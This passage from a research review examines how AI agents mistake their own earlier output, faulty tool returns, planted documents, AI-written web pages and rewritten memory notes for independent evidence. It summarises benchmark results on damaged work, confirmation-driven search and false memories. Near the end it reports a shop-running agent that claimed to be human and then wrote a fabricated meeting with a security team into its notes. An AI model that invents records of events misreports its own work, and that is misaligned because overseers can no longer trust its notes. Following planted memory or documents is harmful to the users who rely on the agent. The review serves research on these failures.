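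The agents could find evidence that supported the work, but they could never access the facts that would have disproved the accusation, which were, for example, on another company's dashboard. So an agent could not be sure that the accusation was false, and taking it seriously was reasonable. It should have left the work in place and asked for the missing evidence. Mao and colleagues measured the damage by running a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting the failures.

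All 14 models damaged correct work in some of their Claude Code runs. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The rate also depended on the software around the model, with Grok 4.5 damaging the work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding program.

The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. The stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had frequently found and cited the evidence for keeping the work, as in 59% of the damaging runs of both Claude models. Agents that adopted wrong tool returns showed the same gap between noticing and acting.

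After an accusation, agents damaged work more often when they had just completed and checked it in the same session (38.5% of runs) than when they had inherited it finished, with a record of how it was done (34.6%). The gap was much larger for some of the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged its own work in 17.5% of runs and inherited work in 6.4%, while the rates for Qwen-3.8-Max were 26.9% and 7.6%. The four weakest models damaged inherited work more often than their own. The two conditions used different tasks, so authorship may not be the cause of these differences.

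The source of the doubt made more difference. The table gives the average share of later events that failed, over all 14 models.

| Where the doubt about the work came from | Later events that failed |
|---|---|
| False rule or record in the project's instructions | 41.9% |
| Planted document, such as a forged security notice | 38.9% |
| Direct accusation from a user or colleague | 38.2% |
| Misleading symptom in the files or system | 14.9% |
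| The agent's own mistaken notes | 4.7% |

The agent's own notes led to by far the least harm, with agents damaging the work in only about 12% of these runs. In one such task, a post on a social network correctly denies a rumour, but the agent's notes later include a doubt about whether the post mistakenly confirmed it. A user then asks the agent to tidy up any loose ends.

The tasks don't isolate whether agents are sceptical of their own notes, though this result might suggest it. The notes expressed a doubt and nobody pressed the agent to act on them, while the accusations blamed the agent for an urgent problem. A note that states a falsehood as fact could have a very different effect, which is a question for the experiments on stored notes.

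Ranjan and colleagues cite an account by Kumaran and colleagues that allows models both to go easy on their own work and to give up work that is correct. On this account, a model is overconfident in an answer it has already given but also overreacts when someone contradicts it. Such an agent would give too little weight to the evidence about its own patch, approving a broken one if nobody objected and abandoning a correct one if somebody did.

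### Why outside claims rarely fooled the relabelled agents

Chen and colleagues also tested how often an agent adopts a false claim as its final answer on problems it had already solved correctly. When the claim came from a user, a calculator or a memory block, the agents adopted it at most 3.3% of the time (one problem in 30). They gave the same wrong answer in up to 3.3% of cases with no planted claim, so the outside claims had no measurable effect. But when the claim appeared in the agent's own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B adopted it 83.3% of the time.

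This looks like the reverse of what happened with real tools, whose errors agents adopted far more often. The main reason is probably that the agents had different tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents had short problems that they could solve themselves, and they had already written out their reasoning when the false claim arrived. They hadn't asked for the claim and could check it against their own work. An agent that calls a code executor or a search engine usually wants the answer from the tool, and often has no answer of its own yet.

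The instructions also encouraged opposite behaviour. Chen and colleagues asked the agent to audit its reasoning, while Yang and colleagues told it to use the code executor. When Chen and colleagues instead told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory block as the truth and not to verify it, the adoption rate rose from 3.3% to 70%. The low rate therefore depends on the agent having been told to check, and is weak evidence of how it treats a tool it has been told to use.

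The 83.3% figure also needs careful interpretation. In the main experiment, the same model reached the right answer on 76.7% of the problems despite a false claim in its own reasoning. That experiment used different problems and a different prompt, and the size of the effect evidently depends heavily on such details.

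## Search results shaped by the agent's guesses or by earlier AI output

An agent searching the web often bases its query on its own guess at the answer, and that guess affects which pages come back. Some websites also save the queries that agents type, and AI systems write many of the pages that search engines index. In each of these ways, model output can come back to a model looking like outside evidence.

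An agent that believes a stranger's false article is credulous, which is different from circular confirmation. Experiments on search often show credulity, but only a few come close to showing circular confirmation.

### Searching for a guess

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions that normally take many steps of web browsing to answer, such as identifying a school from clues about events it held in 2002 and 2003. Fan and colleagues (2026) investigated in *LiveBrowseComp* whether agents discover the answers by browsing or already suspect them. Without any tools, the best model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries.

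Fan and colleagues then traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries took it from the model's own reasoning, not from a page it had retrieved. This share passed 60% in later rounds, even though the agents had read more by then. When a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, the agents used it only 24.7% (GLM-5.1) to 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time. A document counted as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds, so these figures leave out documents that an agent came back to later.

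Searching for one's own guess is a natural way to test it, and the result is evidence as long as the search could have counted against the guess. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested agents on a fixed library of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answers, leaving irrelevant documents and ones that looked relevant but didn't help. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly at least once in four tries.

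| Model | No tools | Search, with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already think, but simple confirmation doesn't explain these results very well. An agent that treated whatever the search returned as support for its guess would have kept its correct guesses and scored about as well as it did without tools. These agents lost most of their correct guesses, so they must have switched to a wrong answer or given none.

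Some of that loss may have been sensible, because the agents had no way to know that someone had removed the documents. If a search would probably find support for a true guess, then finding none is evidence against the guess. Suppose an agent is 50% sure of its answer, and expects to find support 80% of the time if the answer is right and never if it is wrong. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right falls to about 17% (odds of 0.2 to 1).

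The two prompts also differed. The prompt without tools instructed the models to make their best educated guess when uncertain. The default search prompt instructed them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation, and the program required an answer only when they ran out of steps or space. Since a missing answer counted as wrong, some of the drop could come from agents that could still have guessed correctly but didn't submit an answer.

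The experiment shows that agents' own ideas steer their searches, and that a fruitless search can stop them from giving a correct answer. It is weak evidence of circular confirmation, because it doesn't measure whether agents become more confident in a wrong guess by searching for it.

To test agents without the help of memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on them. With tools, the best of the 11 models, GPT-5.4, scored 43.2%, and all 11 scored between 13.8 and 35.8 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the new questions don't seem harder to research. Agents solved many BrowseComp questions in very few search turns but rarely did so on the new ones. This suggests that on BrowseComp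 they probably often guessed the right answer from memory and then searched to check it, which is efficient when the guess is right.

### How a wrong guess narrows a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of documents about fictional people and events to test the effect of a wrong guess. In one experiment, some documents supported the right answer to a question and others supported a wrong one. Agents could make up to eight tool calls to search for and open documents. In one condition, the user suggested that the wrong answer was likely correct, admitted to being unsure, and asked the agent to check.

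That suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 15.2 and 34.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

The models went wrong at different stages. The suggestion made GPT-5.6 Luna 55.5 points less likely to find any document supporting the right answer in its searches. Luna tended to put the suggested name in its queries, and a keyword search favours pages that contain the words in the query. Xiao and Yu cannot tell whether Luna was looking for confirmation or just copying the name from the question. Either way, Luna saw pages that agreed with the suggestion and none that opposed it.

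Agreement of this kind is very weak evidence. If a query containing a person's name returns pages favouring that person whether or not the claim is true, finding such pages has a likelihood ratio close to 1. To weigh the results properly, an agent would have to account for how it found them, and ideally run the same search with the rival's name.

GPT-5.6 Sol's errors also arose in the search. It never gave the suggested wrong answer in the 66 runs where it opened a document supporting the right one. MiniMax M2.5 gave the suggested answer in 45% of such runs, so finding opposing evidence was often not enough for that model.

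These guesses came from a user, so the losses may reflect trust in the user or a tendency to agree. Xiao and Yu also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. This is weak evidence that agents treat their own guesses with more care, because the people in the documents were invented. A model's own guess would presumably rarely match any of them, and a keyword search cannot confirm a name that isn't in the documents.

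An agent's past searches can also narrow its later ones. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten search steps along a dead end and measured how often they switched to a line of search that could reach the answer. For comparison, other runs began with an equally long record of neutral searches. The dead-end record made eight of nine models less likely to switch. For seven of them, the switch rate was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points lower. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of runs after the neutral record and in only 23.5% after the dead-end one.

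It made no detectable difference whether the prompt described the earlier steps as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. Khullar and colleagues similarly found that stating who wrote a patch barely changed how models rated it. These agents seem to keep pursuing a dead end because of the content of the earlier work, regardless of who did it.

### Queries that become web pages

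An agent's guess can also stay online after its session ends. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic describes shopping sites that automatically turn a visitor's search query into a permanent page, which search engines can index. When an agent enters part of a BrowseComp question on such a site, the site creates a page with the agent's words in the address. Another agent with the same question will probably search for similar words, so it may well find that page.

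The page may contain no answer, but it can preserve an earlier agent's guess or how that agent broke the question down. The page is as worthless as the "open Mondays" placeholder as evidence for the guess, though here the agent did not intend to publish anything. If many agents attempt the same question, their similar queries could also produce a cluster of pages that looks like widespread interest in one idea.

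At least one agent worked out where these pages came from, concluding that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle and left "cached query trails on commercial websites that are NOT actual content matches". It inferred this from the pages' content, without a label. The clues were unusually strong, since a shop has little reason to have a page about an obscure puzzle. A placeholder in an ordinary document would be much harder to spot.

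The case shows that circular confirmation is possible, but one correct diagnosis doesn't show how often agents recognize such pages or whether the pages have ever misled an agent. The traces the agents found came from other runs. If the same model left them, agreement with them adds very little evidence, as with the five analysts running one model.

### AI-written pages among the sources

Model output returns in search results far more often as AI-written articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search services and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. The detector classified about 16% of the readable pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably underestimates, because the detector missed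 about 31% of the articles in a test sample from sites known for AI-generated content.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, report a much higher share for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions ask for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, where marketers try to get their brands mentioned. On their more general questions, the January figure was 20.6%, so the share evidently depends a great deal on what people ask. They also used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-written.

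Neither figure measures circularity. An AI-written page may be accurate, checked by a person, or written by a different model. It is circular evidence only if its claims come from an earlier answer by the model now reading it, or from another source that the model has already counted.

### When a model's own answer comes back as a source

Druck and Smith simulated such a loop. They gave a model a question and web pages that a commercial AI service had cited in answering it, and had the model write ten answers with citations. The model then expanded one of its answers into an online article without changing what the answer said. That article replaced one of the original pages, and the model answered the question ten more times. They repeated these steps for up to 20 rounds.

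In a harsher version, the model's articles replaced all the pages after each round. In the most realistic version, each new article joined the original pages in a pool, and a search program picked the passages the model saw.

For questions that compare named things, Druck and Smith call the answers *collapsed* when all ten mention exactly the same things. For more general questions, the answers have collapsed when a model classifies every pair it checks as paraphrases. By the end, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations had collapsed. The table shows some of the results for comparison questions.

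| What happened to the sources | Model | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's articles replaced all of them each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| One article replaced one source each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| One article replaced one source each round | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| One article replaced one source each round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% | 91.7% |
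| One article joined a searchable pool each round | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 73.9% |

When an article by GPT-5.2 Chat replaced just one source, 22.8% of the comparison questions collapsed, compared with 28.7% when its articles replaced every source. No questions collapsed in control runs without the model's own articles.

The final answers depended heavily on chance. When Druck and Smith asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, one streamer who had appeared in half of the first answers soon appeared in all of them, while other frequently mentioned streamers disappeared. Nine runs of the same question ended with different lists. A reader who saw ten identical answers, all with citations, could easily mistake them for a consensus.

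The model also cited its own articles far more often than other pages. In the round after the first one arrived, GPT-5.2 Chat cited its own article 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. The gap remained among pages with the highest scores for directness, organisation and relevance, where the model cited its own 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3%. Its articles may have deserved more citations overall, because they answered the question more directly and were better organised. After adjusting for eight quality scores, Druck and Smith estimate that the model cites a page about 26 percentage points more often if it wrote the page itself.

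They suggest that the model favours its own text, but they didn't test whether it would cite another model's article on the same question just as often. It might, because each article summarises the other sources and covers most of what the model is about to write, which makes it convenient to cite regardless of who wrote it. The quality scores may not fully capture that convenience. Much of the self-preference that earlier studies found when models judged answers also turned out to have ordinary explanations.

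Whatever the reason for the citations, this is the clearest case of circularity in these search experiments, because the model cites an article that contains its own earlier answer. When the article appears alongside the pages it summarises, it only repeats them. The model had no good way to know this, because the article arrived as an anonymous numbered text and the model was prompted to answer from the texts it received.

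Most of the questions also have no single correct answer, so collapse measures a loss of variety more than an increase in false beliefs. The models didn't run their own searches. An agent that can choose its queries and read further might bring in more variety, or it might find more pages that repeat its first answer.

### The Google update that never happened

An invented claim can acquire citations, as Lily Ray shows in *The AI Slop Loop*. She asked Perplexity for the latest news about search-engine optimisation, the business of getting websites to rank highly. Perplexity described a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly made to its ranking system in September 2025. Ray, who works in the field, knew there had been no such update. The two pages Perplexity cited were both AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs.

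The story then appeared on other sites. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features still confidently described the update, including how it had supposedly changed website rankings. When Ray questioned a model further, its answers seemed to reflect that the update had never happened. This resembles what other researchers found with faulty tools, where models could detect an error but fail to act on it.

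Ray's working theory is that the made-up update began in one AI-written article, and automated sites copied it until there were enough citations for AI search services to treat it as fact. Nobody has traced which model wrote which page. If the theory is right, AI systems as a group took in and repeated AI output, but no single system necessarily reused its own. Perplexity, for example, may never have read anything its own model wrote. An individual service could still have made the mistake that Metales and colleagues studied, which is to treat copies of a claim as confirmation of it.

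In January 2026, Ray tested how little it takes to get a false story into AI answers by publishing an article about another fake update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results, were repeating the story and connecting it to Google's real trouble with pizza-related searches in 2024. ChatGPT repeated it too, but added that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to spread it.

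A BBC journalist ran a similar test with an article that named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Claude did not. Google replied that results are poorer on such obscure subjects because there is little reliable information about them. These tests show that AI systems can be credulous, since people planted the claims and each had only one source. They also show how little support a claim needs before AI systems start producing more pages about it.

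### One false article at the top of the results

Agents can be just as credulous when better evidence is easy to find. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents on 587 questions about four fictional worlds, which had a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Agents answered by searching and reading, with up to 100 rounds of tool use. In half of the runs, the agent's first search returned one false article as the top result, while the true articles remained available.

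One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist, and gave readers a reason to disregard the other articles by claiming that the lower figure came from an old draft of the law. An agent that simply counted the articles supporting each figure would have answered correctly.

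| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with one false article ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents hardly searched more than usual when the results included the false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure, so more reading would not have been enough to prevent the error. The prompt already included instructions to be sceptical and compare sources.

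People did much better than the models with the same search tool. On 50 of the questions, they scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The sample is small and comes from one world, but it shows that the available articles were usually enough to reject the false claim. All the models are old, so newer ones may do better.

The experiment shows only that the agent believes false claims too readily. The false claim came from neither the agent's earlier work nor its queries. GPT-5 did generate the fictional worlds, including the true articles, so a preference for its own writing would not explain why it believed the false one.

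The result also doesn't show how much the top position matters, because Shah and Ozgur never placed the false article lower down. Xiao and Yu tested position separately, with newer models. The first page of results always contained the same three documents, and only the order of the right and wrong ones changed. Agents had three tool calls, enough to search once and open both the right and wrong documents. When the wrong document came first, nine of ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the agents received all the evidence in full, without having to search, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

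Claude Opus 5's errors came mostly from what it chose to read. When the wrong document came first, it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 runs where it opened no document supporting the right answer, and in none of the 58 runs where it opened one. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document supporting the right answer in almost every run but still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time.

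## Notes and summaries that agents write for later use

An agent on a long job also rereads notes and summaries of its own earlier work and treats them as a record of what happened. These notes are most useful once the original evidence is gone, which is also when they are hardest to check because the agent has nothing to compare them with.

### From a passing remark to a stored fact

Products that give agents a memory store often use a language model to pick out facts that seem worth keeping and rewrite each one as a short sentence, rather than saving conversations word for word. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how this rewriting affects a remark about a colleague's access rights.

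In one version, someone complaining about a broken coffee machine mentions that "Alice made admin last Friday". The memory product mem0 stores this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." In a later session, Alice asks for something only an admin may have. An agent retrieves the sentence and grants the request, although Alice is a viewer, the lowest of four access levels.

The original conversation showed that someone had made an offhand remark. How reliable that remark is depends on who made it and how they could have known. The sentence saved in the agent's notes leaves out both, so an agent that retrieves it can't tell how far to trust it.

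Kwon put five versions of the remark through mem0 and LangMem, a similar product, and both removed the mention of the speaker every time. A store that kept each message word for word never did, but this difference is partly due to the measure, which checks for words such as "said" or "user". That store adds "user:" to the user's messages.

Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but the five test sentences are flat statements, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." The test therefore shows that rewriting removes a claim's origin, but doesn't show that it removes doubt. A small test of Zep, another memory product, is better evidence about doubt. When a promotion was introduced with "rumor has it", Zep recorded it as plain fact for 11 of 12 people, but it never did this with the wording "probably an admin".

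If a hedge survives the rewriting, retrieval doesn't remove it. The store finds notes by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text means. Kwon found that a simple classifier using only these numbers could separate hedged claims from unhedged ones perfectly. But the hedge barely affects the search, which scores "probably an admin" as about as close to the unhedged claim as a confident paraphrase is. The search therefore doesn't favour the better-supported of two notes.

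### Which words make an agent hesitate

Kwon put the false claim about Alice directly into the prompts of five models and varied only the wording, to separate the effects of doubt and origin. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if the clearance was uncertain. The table shows how often the agent granted Alice access she should not have had.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
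|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to "the system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure recurs because an agent that believed the note granted whatever an admin is allowed to have, so the rate depended on the mix of requests. Four of the five models trusted a claim from an unnamed user about as much as one from an official record. The attribution to the official record was false, and the agents could not check it. Kawada and Kellis found the same weakness when users claimed to have used a calculator.

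Doubtful wording mattered more, but "reportedly" had almost no effect. Kwon examined the explanations that each model gave for 19 of the requests it granted. GPT-4o-mini and Llama ignored the word in all 19. Sonnet mentioned the claim's weak basis in 18 but granted those requests anyway. So even if a memory product preserves a hedge, the agent may overlook it or decide that it isn't a good enough reason to stop.

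When a confident false note lowered Alice's clearance, the three models Kwon tested refused every request she was entitled to make, so they weren't simply inclined to approve requests.

The note was the only evidence about Alice's clearance in these tests, and a company might reasonably want an agent to rely on its records. The rates also come from a handful of constructed situations, so they don't measure how often memory products cause such errors in use. Still, the tests show that current methods of storing notes can discard words that would have changed the agent's decision.

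### One wrong note in many decisions

Kwon also gave agents a wrong conclusion from an early step, without the working behind it, to see how it affected later steps. In a running-total task, one wrong subtotal made all five later totals wrong, as expected, since each total builds on the one before. The decision tasks are more informative. Agents with an inflated budget figure made the wrong decision on about two-thirds of expenses, and agents with an inflated clearance level wrongly granted 77% of requests. These rates hardly differ between the five models, probably because they mostly depend on how many requests would be allowed under the false figure but not the true one.

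The errors didn't grow from step to step, because each decision used the same wrong figure. They could grow if the agent wrote new notes based on the old ones.

A note that was correct when written can also become outdated. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice was an admin and later lost that role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated the record, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the conversation did not mention it, the old record remained, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

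An agent could allow for this if it knew a note's age and how often such facts change. If a fifth of employees change roles each year and nobody returns to an old role, a note about someone's role has an 80% chance of still being right after one year, but only about 51% after three. Mem0's record includes a date that an agent could use to estimate this chance. But LangMem's record, "Alice was promoted to admin last week", will still read "last week" a year later.

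### An outdated note beside the current value

An agent sometimes sees an old note and newer information together. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what four small Qwen3 models do with outdated notes, with and without the current value shown alongside. They wrote two suites of 150 situations each, and in every situation the model had to choose one of three actions.

In the *Benefit* suite, the task depends on a stored fact. For example, a user asks the agent to book their usual airline, and the agent's only record of it is out of date. The models acted on the outdated information 92% to 100% of the time. This is less serious than it sounds, because nothing in the prompt contradicted the note and the models could otherwise only guess. When the memory held both the old and the current airline, the two smaller models chose the old one half the time, while the two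 larger ones almost never did.

The *Safety* suite is a better test of judgement because the prompt always includes the current value. For example, an outdated note might list a meeting in Room A, while a dated calendar entry gives the current location, Room B. The entry is included as text in the prompt, so the agent doesn't call the calendar. Without the note, the models were right at least 98% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran then added the note and made it more plausible in three stages, for instance by giving it a more recent date.

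| Model | Plain outdated note | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The table shows how often each model acted on the outdated value. The plain note misled only the smallest model, but the most plausible version misled the largest model every time. Larger models were therefore better at rejecting a note that was obviously old, but more likely to trust one that looked new.

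The date accounted for much of this. Dating the note later than the calendar entry raised reliance on it by 52 and 56 percentage points for the two larger models, compared with 26 and 15 points for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, averaged over other changes to the note. A difference of one day was enough to raise reliance. The larger models were also better at reading the dates, so they probably followed the note because they identified its date as the later one.

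That rule can make sense, because a note dated Tuesday could record a change to a calendar last updated on Monday. It failed here because the date was false, although the models had some reason to prefer the calendar, which the prompt presented as the current context. A memory program could easily create the same problem by rewriting an old note and giving it the date of the rewrite instead of the date the agent learned the fact.

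Removing the heading that marked the text as a note raised reliance on it by 23 to 39 points, and giving it an official-sounding source raised reliance by 11 to 14 points. The models did not rely on false text more when it was presented as a memory than when it was presented as a document. In Hu and Ramachandran's test, the 0.6B model followed the same text 62% of the time as a document and 31% of the time as a memory, while the 8B model showed no clear difference.

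Most current agents run on far larger models, and the trend may not hold for them. Still, the result suggests that the better a model is at using dates, the more accurate those dates need to be.

### Lessons drawn from a single run

Agents also store lessons, which are notes about how to do a task. Lessons are harder to get right than records of what happened, because often the only feedback is whether the run succeeded or failed. The model writing the lesson then has to infer which of the run's many actions caused that result.

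Lessons from earlier runs help agents on average. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested an agent on eight sets of tasks, including household chores in a simulated home and work with online shopping orders. Its average score was 79.5 without memory and 87.0 when it received short lessons from earlier runs. But with memory, it failed some tasks that it had solved in all three attempts without memory.

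Lee and colleagues collected 355 of these failures across five memory methods, and a judge model traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong. One wrong item was a lesson that a household task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The run it was drawn from contradicted this, but the agent received only the lesson.

The judge found no link to memory in the other 48% of failures. Some inconsistency is normal, and when Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Comparing scores with and without memory can't separate this variation from the harm from a bad lesson.

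Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, isolated that harm by controlling whether the run succeeded. Each of the 256 fictional office tasks, such as backing up files, had two interchangeable tools. A log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other only 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run.

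A new session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory, and chose which tool to try first. Every observation about the tools in the lesson also appeared elsewhere in the prompt, so the lesson should not have changed the choice. One more failure is also weak evidence against a tool with a long record. In one task, the better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs, and another failure would lower its success rate from 84.7% to 84.4%, still well above the other tool's 53.7%.

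After the better tool failed by chance, 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had a memory item with the lesson from that failure, but in only 0.4% when the item was irrelevant or held a lesson from a successful run. Without the lesson, knowing about the failure was almost never enough to make them switch.

Individual models differed widely from the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Opus wrote that a single failure "is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

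In the backup task, Qwen made a bad decision based on a reasonable note. It had written that if the first tool failed, it should try the other one *in the same run*. The next session was a new run in which nothing had failed yet, but Qwen ignored the condition in its note and started with the worse tool.

Some of the switching may have been defensible. In the half of the logs that included a statement that failures were independent, the lesson raised the rate of bad choices by only about 4 percentage points. In the other half, where a recent error could have been a sign of a continuing fault, it raised the rate by about 18 points. But the models also knew about the failure when they had an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, so they had the same reason to suspect a continuing fault.

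The models may also have counted the failure twice, once in the result of the previous run and again in the lesson based on it, which would be a small case of circular confirmation. Nakayashiki's design can't separate this double counting from the effect of the lesson's advice, because no session received a note that repeated the failure without drawing a lesson.

Lucky successes did much less damage. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The instructions for writing lessons could explain why unlucky failures did more damage. They came from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, and after a failure they require the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it. This assumes that something needs fixing, which isn't true when the failure was bad luck.

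Two models were misled much more often by their own lessons than by a planted instruction. Kimi K3 never obeyed a planted note that simply told it to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in 4 of 1,024 answers. But after a chance failure, Kimi K3 followed its own lesson and chose the worse tool in 12.5% of cases, and Grok 4.7 did so in 10.5%. A developer who tested these models only with planted instructions would have concluded that their memory was safe.

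### A wrong rule from repeated examples

A memory store can mislead an agent even if every item in it is correct. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with sets of worked examples that share a coincidental feature. In one set of arithmetic problems, the answer for Tuesday was always double an earlier total. The new problem also mentioned Tuesday but called only for the total, 61, without doubling. Llama 3.2 3B answered 122, although the same response identified 61 as the correct answer.

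In another case, the examples all asked how many minutes someone had left when they arrived, but the new problem asked how long the journey took. The model worked out the correct answer, 8 minutes, then continued with the calculation used in the examples and answered 17. Like the agents that adopted wrong tool returns, it had the right value but didn't use it.

More examples can make the problem worse. On one version of the Tuesday problem, the model answered correctly with up to eight stored examples but doubled the total with 12 or more. The same tendency to follow stored examples helps when their pattern is the right one. In programming tasks, a larger set of examples made the model more likely to stick to the software library version used in the examples.

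The model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether memory had misled it. In two versions of one programming problem, it was about 96% confident both when it correctly followed the examples and when it reverted to an outdated command. Tran and colleagues could often detect from the model's activations, before it answered, that memory was misleading it, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.86 on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. As with the probes for wrong calculator results, this shows that the model contained the information but not that it used it.

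The researchers wrote these examples, so the model wasn't misled by its own notes. The main tests also used a 3-billion-parameter model, and larger models may be better at ignoring a coincidence. Still, the problem would be hard to find by checking a memory store item by item, because it comes from what the items have in common.

### False notes in long-running agents

False notes can also mislead agents outside controlled experiments. In a 2025 project, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game *Pokémon Blue* for hundreds of hours, relying on a summary of its progress and a list of goals. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that false statements about the game sometimes entered both, a problem it calls "context poisoning". The agent then pursued impossible or irrelevant goals, and the errors could take a very long time to undo.

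The agent's mistaken search for an item called TEA shows how such a goal can begin. In later remakes of the game, the player must give TEA to a guard, but the original has no such item. Gemini apparently confused the versions and spent many hours looking for it. For a second run, the developer told the model to ignore its prior knowledge of the game, and the model avoided several errors of this kind. The prompt may also have kept it from using correct knowledge. Once a mistaken goal is on the list, the agent can easily take it at a later step for something it discovered in the game.

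Anthropic reports a case from Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office. The agent kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. On 1 April it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times.

The agent then recorded in its notes a meeting with the security team that never took place. According to the notes, someone at the meeting had explained that the agent's belief that it was human was an April Fool's joke. The agent repeated this explanation to employees and went back to running the shop.

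In this case the false note may have helped by giving the agent a way out of its confusion, but Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. Still, the note described a meeting with a real department, so a later session could easily have mistaken it for a record of something that had happened and relied on it.

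## How errors spread when an agent keeps rereading its own memory

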